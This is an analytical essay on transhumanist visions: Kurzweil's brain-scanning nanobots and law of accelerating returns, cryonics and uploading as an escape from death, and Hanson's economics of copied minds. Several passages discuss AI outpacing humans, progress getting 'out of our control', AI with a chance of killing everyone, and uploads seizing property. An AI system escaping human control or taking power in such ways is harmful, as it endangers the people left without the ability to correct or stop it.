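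A surgeon can place an implant in only a few spots, and the scanners of the time could not show individual connections in a living brain. Kurzweil proposed solving both problems with nanobots, robots the size of blood cells. He told Zacks (2000), in *The Story of the 21st Century*, that he thought of the idea because people kept objecting that scanners lacked the resolution. A scanner can already capture very fine detail if its tip is right next to its target, so billions of nanobots would travel through every capillary in the brain, record the connections and chemical concentrations nearby, and pool their data over a wireless network. This would leave the brain intact, unlike Merkle's slicing.

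Kurzweil said that every part of the plan was feasible in 2000 except for the size and the cost. He based his date of about 2030 on the rate at which technology was shrinking, a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade, or about 176 over thirty years. A red blood cell is roughly eight thousandths of a millimetre across, so the trend leads to a nanobot of that size in 2030 only if engineers in 2000 could have built the whole robot, with its scanner, computer and radio, about 1.4 millimetres wide. Kurzweil cited no such machine. Some parts, such as antennas, also work less well as they shrink.

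Nanobots would alter perception and memory as well as scan the brain. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute had built "neuron transistors" that could detect when a nearby neuron fired, make it fire or stop it from firing, and had used them to control the movements of a living leech. Nanobots with similar devices, placed beside every nerve fibre from the senses, could block real sights and sounds and supply virtual ones. Other nanobots could create new connections in the brain and add artificial memory, and a person who disliked the result could instruct them to leave.

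Kurzweil's *Live forever, uploading the human brain, closer than you think* (Psychology Today, 2000) opens with a woman called Nellie who uses her implants to meet her friend Winston in a virtual Paris café. When she notices something odd about him, Winston, who is an upload, admits that his body died in an accident a few weeks earlier. Kurzweil thought that such minds might exist within 30 years, but in his book he had expected people to move into computers in large numbers only after 2050. They would replace ageing memory circuits first and their whole minds later.

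| Date | What Kurzweil expected |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Displays in glasses and contact lenses; people begin to have relationships with automated personalities |
| 2029 | Direct links between brains and computers; implants for the senses, memory and reasoning start to become available; most people accept machines' claims to be conscious |
| About 2030 | Nanobots scan living brains and provide virtual reality; machines overtake the total computing power of human brains |
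| Shortly before 2050 | The Singularity |
| 2050 to 2099 | People move parts of their minds, then whole minds, into computers |
| 2099 | Software-based people vastly outnumber those who still use neurons |

### Two uses for a scanned brain

Kurzweil distinguished between scanning a brain to understand it and scanning it to "download" it, his word for uploading. To understand a brain, engineers need only sample each region, because the wiring within a region is highly repetitive. They work out the method the region uses, improve it and build it into a machine. Lloyd Watts had already done this for part of the hearing system. His software was modeled on five parallel pathways in the brain and could locate and identify sounds in real time.

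Downloading requires every detail of one person's brain, including its memories, but not an understanding of how the whole brain works. Kurzweil put the data for one brain at thousands of trillions of bytes. He estimated the brain's initial design at only about 100 million bytes, the size of the human genome without its repetitions. In his talk *The Singularity*, he reduced that estimate to 23 million. By either estimate, a particular mind takes at least ten million times as much information as its initial design.

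Kurzweil's comparison explains why he expected engineers to build machines on the brain's general principles before they could copy a particular person. It doesn't show that they would soon understand the brain, because a short set of instructions can still be very hard to follow, and the genome works only inside a living cell that already has the machinery to read it.

Such a machine is engineered AI with some borrowed methods. It has no one's memories or loyalties, and its designers choose what to keep. Kurzweil wrote that they could discard aspects of human thinking that were not useful in a machine, though they would have to take care not to lose valuable ones too. He did not specify which aspects were valuable. A company that wants a tireless accountant might leave out pity because it has no obvious use for it. On Kurzweil's schedule, then, research towards uploading would produce powerful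 AI without human attachments decades before most people could upload.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil thought this sequence was inevitable because of what he called the law of accelerating returns. Under this law, each stage of an evolutionary process supplies better tools for the next, so the process speeds up. He regarded technology as a continuation of biological evolution. The first cells took billions of years to appear. Once DNA could record the results of evolution's experiments, new body plans arose within tens of millions of years, and human technology now changes within a few years.

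The model behind his curve for computing power has two steps. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that V is proportional to W, and that better computers add to knowledge faster:

V = aW and dW/dt = bV, so W grows as e^(abt).

That is the ordinary exponential. Adding spending that grows as e^(ct) gives:

dW/dt = ab × e^(ct) × W, so W grows as exp[(ab/c) × e^(ct)].

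Now the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil's equations lead to the double exponential he claimed, although the solution he printed grows more slowly because it has only t² in the exponent.

The result depends heavily on V, the computing power a dollar buys, being proportional to W, what engineers know. Kurzweil called this assumption conservative, since separate inventions multiply one another's effects. But if good ideas get harder to find, so that doubling W less than doubles V, growth no longer accelerates. Rising spending can keep growth exponential at a steady rate, but growth slows further once spending levels off.

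Critics more often objected that every exponential trend runs out of resources, just as rabbits that reach Australia multiply until they run short of food. Kurzweil agreed that each particular technology follows an S-shaped curve, but he argued that a new technology takes over when the old one reaches its limit. Relays replaced electromechanical calculators, followed by vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected flat chips to reach their limit by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace them. The four earlier replacements are good evidence for a fifth, but they do not guarantee that it will come on time.

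Randy Isaac, the head of basic science at IBM, suggested that Moore's law was only "a set of industry expectations and goals". Chip makers may achieve a certain rate of progress because they all plan for it. Kurzweil replied that the trend went back to the machines that processed the 1890 census, long before there was a chip industry to set expectations. This is a good answer to Isaac, though the 49 machines on Kurzweil's chart were famous, and machines often become famous because they are unusually fast for their price.

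Kurzweil's later figures are evidence against the acceleration he had described. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, whereas his 2001 curve implied an increase of about 220,000 times by 2023. The reported increase is a doubling roughly every 16 months, slower than the yearly doubling he had reported for the 1990s. In 2001 he had emphasized that his chart curved upwards even on a logarithmic scale, but in 2024 he described the trend as a roughly straight line, which suggests a steady rate of exponential growth.

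Another objection was that a computer as powerful as a brain would still need the right software, and Douglas Hofstadter worried that "our brains may be too weak to understand themselves". Kurzweil answered that the brain consists of a few hundred specialised regions, which researchers were already starting to understand one at a time. Engineers have since found another way around Hofstadter's worry by training large language models on vast amounts of data, without scanning anybody's brain. Kurzweil's own examples of progress in 2024 include two of these models, GPT-4 and Gemini.

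Like Vinge, Kurzweil thought competition would keep AI research going whatever people decided. When his company sold speech-recognition software, it could charge perhaps a quarter of the full price for the previous version and could not give away the one before that. Rivals that fell behind went out of business. To stop companies from making machines more intelligent, he said, "we'd have to repeal capitalism". He compared ethical debates to stones in a stream, which the water runs around.

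These are stronger reasons to expect more intelligent machines than to expect people to merge with them. Kurzweil's customers wanted software that recognised speech better, and if an AI does a job best on its own, competition favours selling it that way. The law also supports more intelligent machines better than it supports a merger, because in Kurzweil's history of evolution each new process leaves the old one behind, as technology did with DNA. In his 2008 Scientific American article, he wrote that the next milestone would be for machines to create their own successors "without human intervention".

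### One population

Kurzweil reassured readers that people and machines would not form the two separate sides that a conflict needs. Human civilisation would produce the machines and model them on the brain, while people would put the same technology in their own brains. "This is not an alien invasion," he wrote in Psychology Today. He ended by asking what the difference is between a human brain enhanced a trillionfold by implants and a computer based on a brain scan and then expanded a trillionfold.

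An enhanced brain and a computer might want different things. The brain began as a person with particular friends and a sense of right and wrong, whereas the computer began with whatever its designers kept. If Kurzweil is right that this makes no difference in the end, his question is less comforting than he intended, because starting from a person would do nothing to make the result kinder.

The original brain may not stay in control of an enhanced person. After a trillionfold enhancement, it supplies a trillionth of the whole. Kurzweil reckoned that electronic circuits were more than ten million times faster than neurons. If the added parts had to wait one second for the brain to approve a decision, that would be like a person waiting 116 days. An enhanced person in a hurry would be tempted to let the machinery decide, and someone who did this often enough would no longer be in control.

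Belonging to one population does not prevent conflict either, since humans already belong to one and still fight wars. Merging with machines would give them new ways to attack each other. Kurzweil warned that a government, an extremist group or one clever individual could put trillions of undetectable nanobots into a water supply to monitor people's thoughts and even control them. Hackers might also take over the nanobots that people had chosen to install.

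Some people would refuse to merge. Kurzweil predicted that superhuman intelligences would seem to them like "transcendent servants" who met all their needs using only a trivial part of the machines' abilities. In his talk, he said that apart from this help, these people "really won't notice" the Singularity. Yet in his book's outline of 2099, people without implants cannot take a meaningful part in conversation with those who have them. Those who refused would depend entirely on beings they could not understand, argue with or vote out. Kindness may well take those beings almost no effort, but that does not give them a reason to be kind. Kurzweil expected them to be kind because they would revere their biological origins. Moravec, who was no less enthusiastic about robots, had at least proposed taxes and built-in laws.

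The most serious difficulty is that machines would overtake people before most people had merged with them. Kurzweil expected machines to reach human-level intelligence around 2029, when implants for healthy people would only be coming onto the market and most people would still be decades from uploading. He also thought that a machine at the human level would "necessarily soar past it", because it could learn in weeks what takes a person 20 years and immediately pass the knowledge to other machines. He estimated that a $1,000 computer in 2030 would match a thousand brains, and that ten million such computers, costing $10 billion, would match the brains of the entire human race. For several decades there would be two populations after all, with nearly everybody in the unmerged one.

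Kurzweil could reply that no single machine would leap ahead and that people would have time to adapt, because tens of thousands of projects were advancing in small steps, each just the next version of some company's product. This is a sensible argument for a soft takeoff, but it is hard to reconcile with his description of the Singularity, in which progress "will literally get out of our control" and people lose the illusion that they can pull the plug.

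Kurzweil held the first three claims about uploading. He thought it possible and, given economic competition, inevitable. He also thought it desirable, because he believed that the purpose of life is to evolve, and he called freeing the mind from its biological limits "an essential spiritual quest". But he doubted that a copy of his brain would be him. *The Singularity Is Near* (September 2005) still predicted the merger and dated the Singularity to 2045. *The Singularity Is Nearer* keeps that date, still predicts human-level AI in 2029, and now describes the merger as extending the brain with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud.

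He did not make the fourth claim in his 2000 article, his 2001 essay or his interview with Zacks. In them he mainly discussed the dangers of engineered diseases and runaway or hostile nanobots, and never asked whether an upload would be more or less dangerous than an engineered AI. He told Zacks that people would have to "infuse" the next stage of evolution with human values, which suggests that he did not expect merging to do this automatically. Joy quotes him as giving humanity a "better than even" chance of making it through the dangers of the new technologies, though he added that people had always accused him of being an optimist.

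## Uploading as an escape from death

Kurzweil wanted people to upload because he thought the purpose of life is to evolve. Many Extropians had a more personal reason, which was not wanting to die. In *Souls in Silicon* (Pohl and Moravec, 1993), an article for *Omni*, Moravec and the science-fiction writer Frederik Pohl presented uploading as something a doctor might offer. In their scenario, you are nearly 90 and have just started to think about how to enjoy your retirement when your doctor tells you that you have six months to live. He explains that your body will certainly die, but that this death doesn't have to be fatal, because you are a possible candidate for a "mind transplant".

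A patient who agrees to be uploaded is trying to save his own life, and may never have asked whether uploads would be more or less dangerous to other people than engineered AI.

### An open-ended lifespan

According to *The Politics of Transhumanism*, Max More changed his surname from O'Connor to remind himself "always to improve, never to be static", and he and Morrow included life extension in what they meant by "extropy". In version 3.11 of *Principles of Extropy*, a statement dating back to the late 1980s, More (2003) called for greater intelligence, "an open-ended lifespan" and the removal of biological limits on development. He thought it absurd to accept natural limits on life meekly, and he looked forward to people merging with their technology in a "posthuman synthesis". Humanity+, the transhumanist organisation behind *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, still regards the 2003 version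 as current.

More does not mention uploading in the document. He expected technologies such as genetic engineering, smarter computer interfaces and molecular nanotechnology to transform life, so a member could share his aim and hope to achieve it through medicine alone. More also suggested that longer lives might make people wiser and less reckless. Someone who expects to be alive in 2500 has a reason to care what the world will be like then, but he also has far more to lose than a mortal person, which might make him ruthless in protecting himself.

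### Merkle's case for uploading

In a 1993 *Extropy* article, reprinted in *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More 2013), Merkle argued that people already alive could hope to upload. He began with a short proof that a computer can model the brain, because the brain is a material object, the laws of physics describe how material objects behave, and a computer can model those laws. He spent most of the article on how large the computer would have to be.

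Merkle first considered recording the type and position of every atom in the brain, which would take about 100 bits per atom, or 10²⁸ bits in total. Describing 10¹⁵ synapses at 100 bits each would take only 10¹⁷. His lowest figure came from Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research, who had analysed experiments on how much people remember of texts, pictures, music and nonsense syllables. People retained about two bits a second whatever the material, which adds up to little more than 10⁹ bits in a lifetime, or a few hundred megabytes. Landauer had not measured skills such as riding a bicycle, and Merkle chose 10¹⁸ bits to be safe. He expected a computer with that much memory to fit into a cubic centimetre early in the 21st century.

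Merkle admitted that any model would eventually behave differently from the original brain. He thought this hardly mattered if the errors were smaller than the effects of a beer, a cup of coffee or a night's sleep. But the effects of a beer wear off, while an error that made an upload slightly less fearful every day would be permanent, and after some years it might matter a great deal to the upload and the people around him.

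Merkle's main obstacle was time. He joked that human hardware fails after about 70 years, erasing the software, and that he had already used 41 of his. He thought the technology was only a few decades away and that anyone who might not live that long could arrange to be frozen and "suspended until you can be uploaded". He imagined an upload who is enjoying a simulated orgy and asks the scientist questioning him to come back when the party is over, but Merkle did not discuss what such a person might do to other people.

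### A second way to revive the frozen

Cryonics is the practice of freezing people soon after legal death in the hope that future technology can revive them. It had close ties to the Extropians. Goertzel reports that More was the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American cryonics company, and More later became its president. According to Alcor's magazine, *Cryonics* (1994), five members of Alcor's staff and freezing team had to leave the Extropy Institute's first conference early to freeze a patient.

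Robert Ettinger proposed cryonics in a 1964 book but could not say how anyone would revive the patients. In 1986 Drexler suggested sending molecular machines into the frozen tissue to repair it cell by cell. Joe Strout, then a doctoral student in neuroscience, warned in *Cryonics* (1998) that such repair might be extremely difficult or even impossible, and offered uploading as an alternative.

Strout's method begins by slicing and photographing the frozen brain, much as in Merkle's 1989 plan. Software turns the pictures into lists of neurons, synapses and their properties. These lists configure a "brain emulator", a device that incorporates everything scientists know about human brains in general. The patient then wakes up in an artificial body. Neuroanatomists also freeze tissue before slicing it, so Strout wrote that "cryonics patients are partly uploaded already".

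Repair has to leave the cells alive and working, whereas a scan only has to record enough of the damaged cells to work out their original structure. Uploading also suited people who had paid to have only their heads frozen, since nobody would have to grow them a new body. Strout thought offering both repair and uploading would help recruit members, because someone who doubted one might believe in the other.

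His timetable shows why anyone interested in uploading might need cryonics. He expected scientists to upload a worm by 2020, a mouse by 2050 and a human by 2080, when a reader who was 30 in 1998 would be 112. The simulated fly brain of 2024 had far more neurons than a worm, but it would not have met his standard. Strout (1997), in *Directions for the Future*, had warned that without an accurate model of how the brain changes over the long term, an upload could not form new memories.

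Cryonicists still distinguish the two methods. In *Revival Scenarios*, de Wolf describes a later proposal by Merkle that combines them by destructively scanning the frozen brain, repairing the damage in software, and then bringing the patient back as a biological person. The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth goes further than Strout did. He says in Air & Space's *The Quest to Upload Your Mind Into the Digital Space* that reviving a frozen body "isn't really on the horizon", and he puts his hopes in uploading instead.

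### The weakest premise

The case for freezing yourself in order to upload later has five premises.

1. A person's memories and personality depend on lasting structures in the brain.
2. Freezing preserves those structures, or enough traces to reconstruct them.
3. Somebody will keep the brain frozen until uploading is possible.
4. Somebody will then be able and willing to upload it.
5. The mind that wakes up will be the person who died.

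If all five premises are true, freezing can save your life. But someone who gives each premise an independent 80 per cent chance of being true should put their chance of survival at only about one in three.

Merkle and Strout had reasonable evidence for premise 1, though Merkle expected patients to lose their short-term memory. Premise 5 relies on pattern identity, which is disputed but has serious arguments behind it. Premise 3 had a mixed record by 1998. James Bedford, a psychology professor, had been in cold storage since January 1967. Ann DeBlasio, the wife of a New Jersey police officer, was also stored, but a badly welded valve on her capsule broke and nobody could refill the capsule with liquid nitrogen. When a cryonicist went to recover her body in 1980, it had decayed.

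Premise 2 is the weakest. Later generations can build better scanners and computers, but they can't recover lost information, so freezing has to preserve it using the methods available at the time. Those methods were often poor. In an interview from the early 1970s that *Cryonics* printed in 1998, a cryonicist called Cummings said her group had taken some first steps where one woman died, but did not start perfusion, which pumps protective fluid through the blood vessels, until about ten hours after her death. By the late 1990s cryonicists disagreed about how well freezing worked. After *Cryonics* published "The Failure of Cryonics" by Saul Kent, many correspondents agreed that the field needed more research, and just as many were optimistic about the existing techniques (*Cryonics* 1998).

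It was also hard to test whether freezing had worked, because nobody knew exactly what it had to preserve. *Uploading by the Microtome Procedure* (Strout, 1997) cautioned that the shape of the neurons and their connections might not be enough. Strout was sure that some of the relevant information lay in the chemistry of each synapse and the location of ion channels in a neuron's membrane. If damage left a gap in the record, the emulator might fill it with whatever is typical of human brains, and the patient might wake up with an ordinary temper instead of his own.

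Strout's view of identity makes such losses less alarming. He thought being the same person is a matter of degree, so someone who lost a tenth of his memories would still mostly survive. But uploading can't help a patient whose brain has kept almost nothing, because repair and scanning both depend on premise 2.

Cummings answered these doubts by reasoning that her father, frozen in a capsule, was no more dead than he would have been in the ground. Apart from the cost, which she put at about $10,000 and then $1,000 a year, she saw "everything to gain, absolutely nothing to lose". This is a good argument for trying an unlikely treatment on someone who has already died, but a poor one for building a dangerous machine, which could kill other people.

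### Why a mortal person might welcome AI

Someone who mainly wants to avoid dying has a reason to favour whichever technology will save him soonest, which could be an AI able to work out how to upload him. Filiss cites Drexler's estimate that machine intelligences could do a million years of research in one year. At that rate, they would finish a fifty-year research programme in 26 minutes if it required no slow experiments.

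According to Goertzel, other Extropians concentrated on life extension, nanotechnology or genetic engineering, but Yudkowsky thought it best to build a computer smarter than people and let it solve those problems. Goertzel does not say that Yudkowsky was trying to save his own life, and Yudkowsky's reasoning works just as well for someone who wants to save everybody.

However, an AI that can upload people may not be willing to. Filiss expected machines to outclass uploads quickly and to have "a code of values we can only speculate on". He thought that people who were no longer useful would become a liability even to the friendlier machines.

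How much risk a selfish person should accept depends on his age and his confidence in cryonics. Suppose Ruth, the sixty-year-old brain surgeon, expects AI in 20 years. She thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone, including people who have been frozen, but will otherwise upload anyone who wants it. Waiting for brain research to make uploading possible would take 60 years and carry a 5 per cent risk of the same disaster. Ruth has a 70 per cent chance of living another 20 years and no chance of living another 60. Without cryonics, she therefore has a 49 per cent chance of survival with AI, compared with none if people wait.

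If Ruth arranges to be frozen and cryonics works with probability c, her chance of escaping death is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3c) by the AI route and 0.95c by waiting, so waiting is better for her if c is above about 0.66. Her newborn granddaughter is almost sure to live 20 years and has a 90 per cent chance of living 60, so even without cryonics her chance is about 70 per cent with AI and 86 per cent if everyone waits. An old person who wants to escape death may therefore take a risk that is bad for the young, but confidence in cryonics removes much of the reason to hurry.

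Some people with the same motive preferred uploading. Den Otter had recommended the brain emulation project to the Extropians' list out of concern for his own survival. *Mind Uploading Home Page* (Strout, 2006) used the motto "Robots shall inherit the Earth; and they shall be Us..." Strout's reading list, *References* (Strout, 2002), includes an article in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote that robots would inherit the Earth, but that they would be our children. That may satisfy someone who cares about the future of intelligence, but it doesn't help someone who wants to live to see it. Strout's motto expresses a preference about who should inherit the Earth, and it does not imply that uploads would treat the remaining humans better than robots would.

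These people also had little control over when the technology they wanted would arrive. Drexler, interviewed in the same issue of *Cryonics* as Strout's article, doubted that medical goals would much affect how fast molecular machines developed.

### The people left behind

In *The Extropian Creed*, Goertzel attacked the Extropian movement for combining advanced technology with a libertarianism that he thought lacked compassion. He did not object to uploading, and in his essay *Liberating Minds from Brains* he even speculated that a psychic link might join a mind to its copy.

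His most striking evidence comes from the writer Mark Dery's 1993 interview with Moravec. When Dery asked about the social and economic effects of robots, Moravec called these effects "largely irrelevant", since people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". He said that there had always been unhappy lives and horrible deaths, and that what matters in the long run is what is left over. Moravec replied "But I would" when Dery said that he would not compare failed strains of reptile with people at the bottom of society.

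Goertzel conceded that Moravec was playing devil's advocate. Moravec also published his plan to retire the whole human race on pensions that same year, so he had clearly thought about the effects he called irrelevant. The exchange is better evidence of what Moravec thought mattered in the long run than of how he wanted people to be treated. An Extropian who hoped to live forever could not easily share his attitude, because such a person wants to be part of what remains.

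Goertzel once suggested on the Extropian mailing list that compassion is an ethical universal. Some members insulted him, others answered with arguments in the style of the libertarian novelist Ayn Rand, and the discussion then returned to its earlier subjects. His friend Sasha Chislenko, a generous man in private, told him half in jest that air should have a price and that people who couldn't pay should suffocate. Goertzel also noticed that Extropians wrote little about how wealth from new technology would reach the poor. He feared that cyborg despots might one day sell air at fifty dollars a cubic metre and cite Extropian writings in their defence.

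Filiss described a less dramatic way people could fall behind. Uploads would never die, so they would keep their jobs, professional skills and fortunes instead of leaving their wealth to the next generation. More and more workers would work for uploads. Isaac Asimov had made a similar complaint about cryonics at a science-fiction convention in 1972. He said, "make room for new people", and saw little value in billions of frozen bodies.

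More's *Principles* come closest to an Extropian answer, though he did not write them as a reply to Goertzel. He expected economic growth and the resources of space to provide for a larger and longer-lived population. He called benevolence a virtue, meaning a disposition to help others without any duty to sacrifice one's own interests. He also wanted each person to be free to decide how to change or "to stay the same". This rules out the contempt in Moravec's remark and protects people who refuse to upload from being forced to. But someone who wants to upload and can't afford it would have no claim to help and would have to rely on the kindness of those who can.

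More's respect for individual choice also affects what people may do about a dangerous technology. He opposed coercing people for the good of society as a whole, but allowed it for self-protection. A person who could show that someone else's AI or upload endangered his life would therefore have a case for stopping it. More did not say how great the danger would have to be.

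## A world where uploads arrive before AI

Goertzel complained that Extropians wrote little about how wealth from new technology would reach the poor. Robin Hanson did, though he expected most of the poor to be uploads. While working at NASA, he posted *Down and Out in Nanoland* (Hanson, 1990) to an internet newsgroup on nanotechnology. He claimed that cheap copying of minds might leave most people "near the edge of poverty", and asked readers where the argument went wrong. He expanded the argument in "If Uploads Come First", published in *Extropy* in 1994, into a forecast of wages, values and politics in a world of copied minds.

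### Porting a mind

Hanson's forecast applies only if uploading works before engineered AI does. After nine years of AI research, he suspected that designing an intelligent system from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks people would ever face. If so, computers could match the brain's power well before anyone knew how to program them with human intelligence.

Uploading would get around this, because its makers need to understand only the brain's small parts. Hanson compared it to "porting" software to a new kind of machine, which programmers can do without understanding how the software works, as long as they know the language it is written in. He referred readers to Merkle for the practical side and to Charles Platt's novel *The Silicon Man* for a fictional account.

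It matters that uploads come before AI because human minds remain scarce until somebody builds an AI that can replace them. Until then, Hanson thought, people would still have to work for a living, however many electronic aids they wore. He compared having loyal human-level AIs to owning a hundred slaves as skilled as yourself, which would leave hardly any point in working. He put uploads first because they might be easier to make, and did not argue that AIs would be harder to control.

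### What a copy earns

A human worker takes some twenty years to raise and train, but a copy of an upload can start work at once. The supply of skilled workers could therefore grow as fast as factories could build computers to run them. Hanson asked readers to imagine somebody offering to pay for a copy of an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. The copy would start without her possessions, job or spouse. He thought she might agree if the copy's life would be worth living, which would require a wage that covers its hardware loan and some minimum income.

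Suppose, with invented numbers, that contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year. Hardware for a copy costs $30,000 a year in loan repayments, and Ines, the first lawyer to upload, would want at least $20,000 a year to live on, including electricity. A copy of Ines would have $50,000 more than it needs, so she makes one, and her copies do the same. As the number of lawyers grows, the wage falls, and the copying stops being worthwhile for Ines and her copies at $50,000. But another uploaded lawyer, Oskar, is content with $10,000, so his copies are worth making until the wage falls to $40,000. Below $50,000, all the new lawyers are copies of Oskar. If hardware later becomes ten times cheaper, the wage can fall to $13,000, which few lawyers with biological bodies could live on.

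Hanson later generalized this in an interview with Gizmodo, saying that the wage for a job falls to the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus the cost of training one upload divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two productive uploads to compete for the work. Because the copies share the cost of training, even jobs in which no upload has experience are not safe for long. If training an upload costs $1 million and 100,000 copies share the cost, it adds $10 to the price of each. Hanson conceded on the Extropians' list in 2000 that the first company to make uploads might hold patents that kept wages higher for a while, but competitors would eventually find substitutes.

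Total wealth still rises. Suppose clients hire 1,000 contract lawyers at a wage of $100,000 and 10,000 at $40,000, with demand growing steadily in between. When the wage falls to $40,000, the original 1,000 lawyers each lose $60,000 a year, or $60 million in total, and their clients save the same amount. The clients also hire 9,000 more lawyers, whose work is worth $70,000 each on average and costs $40,000, for a further gain of $270 million a year. The clients could repay the original lawyers in full and still be much better off.

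Hanson wanted people to benefit by owning assets. Someone with shares in the firms that lend to uploads could stop working and still get richer. To support people who owned too little, he suggested taxing uploads and their copies, though he noted that if each copy is counted separately, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich.

Hal Finney, a regular on the list, doubted that the uploads themselves would gain. Hanson had written that being poorer would not be bad from the copies' own point of view, because choosing to copy showed that they preferred many poor copies to one rich one. Finney replied that each upload might prefer a thousand copies earning $1 million each to a million copies earning $1,000 each. But each might still find it rational to make one or two more copies, and together they would end up with the outcome none of them wanted.

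Hanson answered that when competition lowers a price, the sellers' loss is the buyers' gain, so there is no net harm, and some redistribution would leave every creature better off. He was right about the total, but Finney was asking about the uploads, who may not be the buyers. Two days later Hanson acknowledged that such transfers are usually not arranged, and added that people could protect themselves by diversifying their investments. That helps someone who owns property before the change, but not a copy that begins life in debt and has nothing to invest.

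### The people who get copied

Oskar outnumbers Ines because he asks for less, though he may be no better at contract law. Hanson thought the same would happen throughout the economy. Among ordinary humans, evolution changes values slowly, because generations are long and children don't reliably take after their parents. A copy starts with all its original's values. If 1,000 people upload and all but one refuse to copy themselves, while that one doubles her numbers every month, her copies outnumber the other uploads after ten months and pass a million after twenty.

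Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", since such people would be the most likely to repay. An experimenter could also give a copy the equivalent of a drug, or torture it, then restore its earlier state and try something else. Hanson did not recommend such experiments and suspected ordinary human variety would make them unnecessary, but he thought someone would do them if they worked.

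In the long run, he expected selection to favour whatever values earned a family of copies the highest return on its investments. Uploads who were reluctant to copy themselves would become a smaller share of the population, while those who copied themselves for pleasure would run out of money. Comforts that did not make anyone more productive would disappear. Children would mostly disappear too, because a copied adult costs less and can work immediately. A copy that ran out of money would lose its hardware, and selection would favour uploads who thought this was not much worse than being too drunk to remember a party.

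Hanson's argument shows how uploads could have very different aims from humanity's even if every upload is a perfect copy of somebody, because they could all descend from a few dozen unusual people. Moravec had expected competition to make uploads replace parts of their minds, but Hanson's argument depends only on whose minds get copied.

These uploads would not necessarily be dangerous. Hanson suggested that lenders might refuse anyone whose copies had deliberately defaulted, which would favour families that kept their promises. But this would not favour kindness to people who are neither customers nor lenders, and it is hard to deter an upload who doesn't mind losing a copy. Bostrom later developed the ideas of copying and competition in *The Future of Human Evolution*, with a scenario he called "The Mindless Outsourcers".

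Sandberg noticed that Hanson had assumed a mind can't be taken apart. In a 1997 message to the list, he agreed that this was likely at first, since a sense of humour may depend on a person's whole neural network, but he expected this to change once people learned to reverse-engineer their minds. Hanson had allowed for this by treating the upload era as temporary. He thought the future would be particularly hard to predict once people could merge minds, split off parts of them or build affordable human-level AI. The familiar human design would therefore last only for a time, though that time might feel very long to a fast upload.

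### Seven millimetres tall

In *Lillipution Uploads* (Hanson, 1992), Hanson observed that the idea of living as software in a virtual world repelled many people. To make uploading less strange, he suggested giving uploads tiny human bodies instead, with real plants and wooden churches to scale.

Hanson assumed that a brain needs about 10¹⁵ bits of memory. In Drexler's designs for mechanical computers built atom by atom, a bit takes up 40 cubic nanometres, so the memory would fill 0.04 cubic millimetres. Hanson allowed the same space again for processors. The total is about 19 million times smaller than the 1,500 cubic centimetres inside a human skull, so the body can be 266 times shorter (the cube root of 19 million), which makes a six-foot person about 7 millimetres tall. Small limbs swing faster, so the upload moves about 266 times as fast as we do and needs a mind fast enough to control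 its body.

In the 1994 version, Hanson assumed that a brain running at ordinary speed needs 10¹⁵ instructions a second. He described an upload with a body about 7 millimetres tall that moves about 260 times faster than ours and uses 16 watts. Such a person would glow in air and might prefer to live underwater. An artificial sun could rise and set 260 times a day. Hanson thought billions of these uploads could live in one high-rise building if it had enough power and cooling. One billion would need 16 gigawatts, roughly the output of sixteen large nuclear reactors.

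Easy copying would also make uploads easy to steal. If pirates stole one copy of someone, millions of copies might end up "tortured into working as slaves", and the torture would leave no physical evidence. Hanson expected uploads to be somewhat paranoid. They might rig their skulls to self-destruct if anyone broke in, and without strong cryptography they would be wary of travelling as a signal.

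The law might allow a similar fate. In July 2000 Robert Bradbury asked the list who would own the hardware and whether an upload would have human rights or be "a simple slave mind". Hanson replied by asking what would happen if the first upload was a cryonics patient, and so already legally dead.

### The case against delay

Hanson expected voters to react badly to competition from "machine-people", but he thought bans would fail. Without a world government or strong treaties, some country would develop uploads anyway. Even with a world government, people might upload in secret.

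Finney thought that workers would vote for restrictions to save their jobs, and that uploads with legal rights would be much less profitable for companies. Hanson replied that most people would benefit if their investments were well diversified. He also asked how hard other nations would try to stop a country that had made most of its citizens rich by allowing uploads. The claim that bans fail depends on the answer, which was unknown at the time.

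He argues against delay because computers keep improving while politicians hold up uploading. If uploading arrives when computers are barely adequate, the first upload is slow and expensive to copy, so other people have time to follow. If it arrives twenty years later, the first upload can run fast and be copied cheaply, and its copies may fill most jobs before a second person has uploaded. Delay would therefore make the change more sudden and its benefits less equal, and sudden changes risk war and social unrest.

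This is a good argument about equality among uploads, but it is weaker for everyone else, who could use the time to prepare. Hanson advised his readers to buy shares and property, and he wanted new financial institutions that would let people trade part of their future wages for other investments. Both would take years. He did ask researchers to help speed up uploading, but his reason was to make the change less sudden, not to forestall a more dangerous AI.

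The bioethicist James Hughes called the scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007) reprints the e-mail argument that followed. Hanson protested that he had mainly been forecasting, not recommending. He had described low wages in his article without praising them, but he had also told "level heads" to accept uploads, so Hughes had some reason to read the article as advocacy.

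Hughes wanted to slow the transition, limit copying and pass labour laws, including one that would reserve 30 per cent of each upload's processing time for its own enrichment. Hanson answered that any policy that raised wages far above the cost of an upload would prevent most uploads from existing. Hughes agreed but accepted that outcome, because he thought only people who already exist have rights. Hanson thought creating someone whose life is worth living was good, so he counted the missing uploads as a loss. Hughes also regarded the scenario as a version of runaway AI, with "individual viral egos instead of one monolithic AI", and called both existential risks.

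### Would uploads revolt?

Hanson considered whether uploads might refuse to repay their loans and seize everyone else's property. He compared them to short people planning to kill all the tall people one night, who could do it if they coordinated but know blond people might be next, and have close friends who are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or masters and slaves. He concluded that the best way to keep the peace was to let uploads live, work, borrow and lend among ordinary people, and that treating them as property might be especially unwise.

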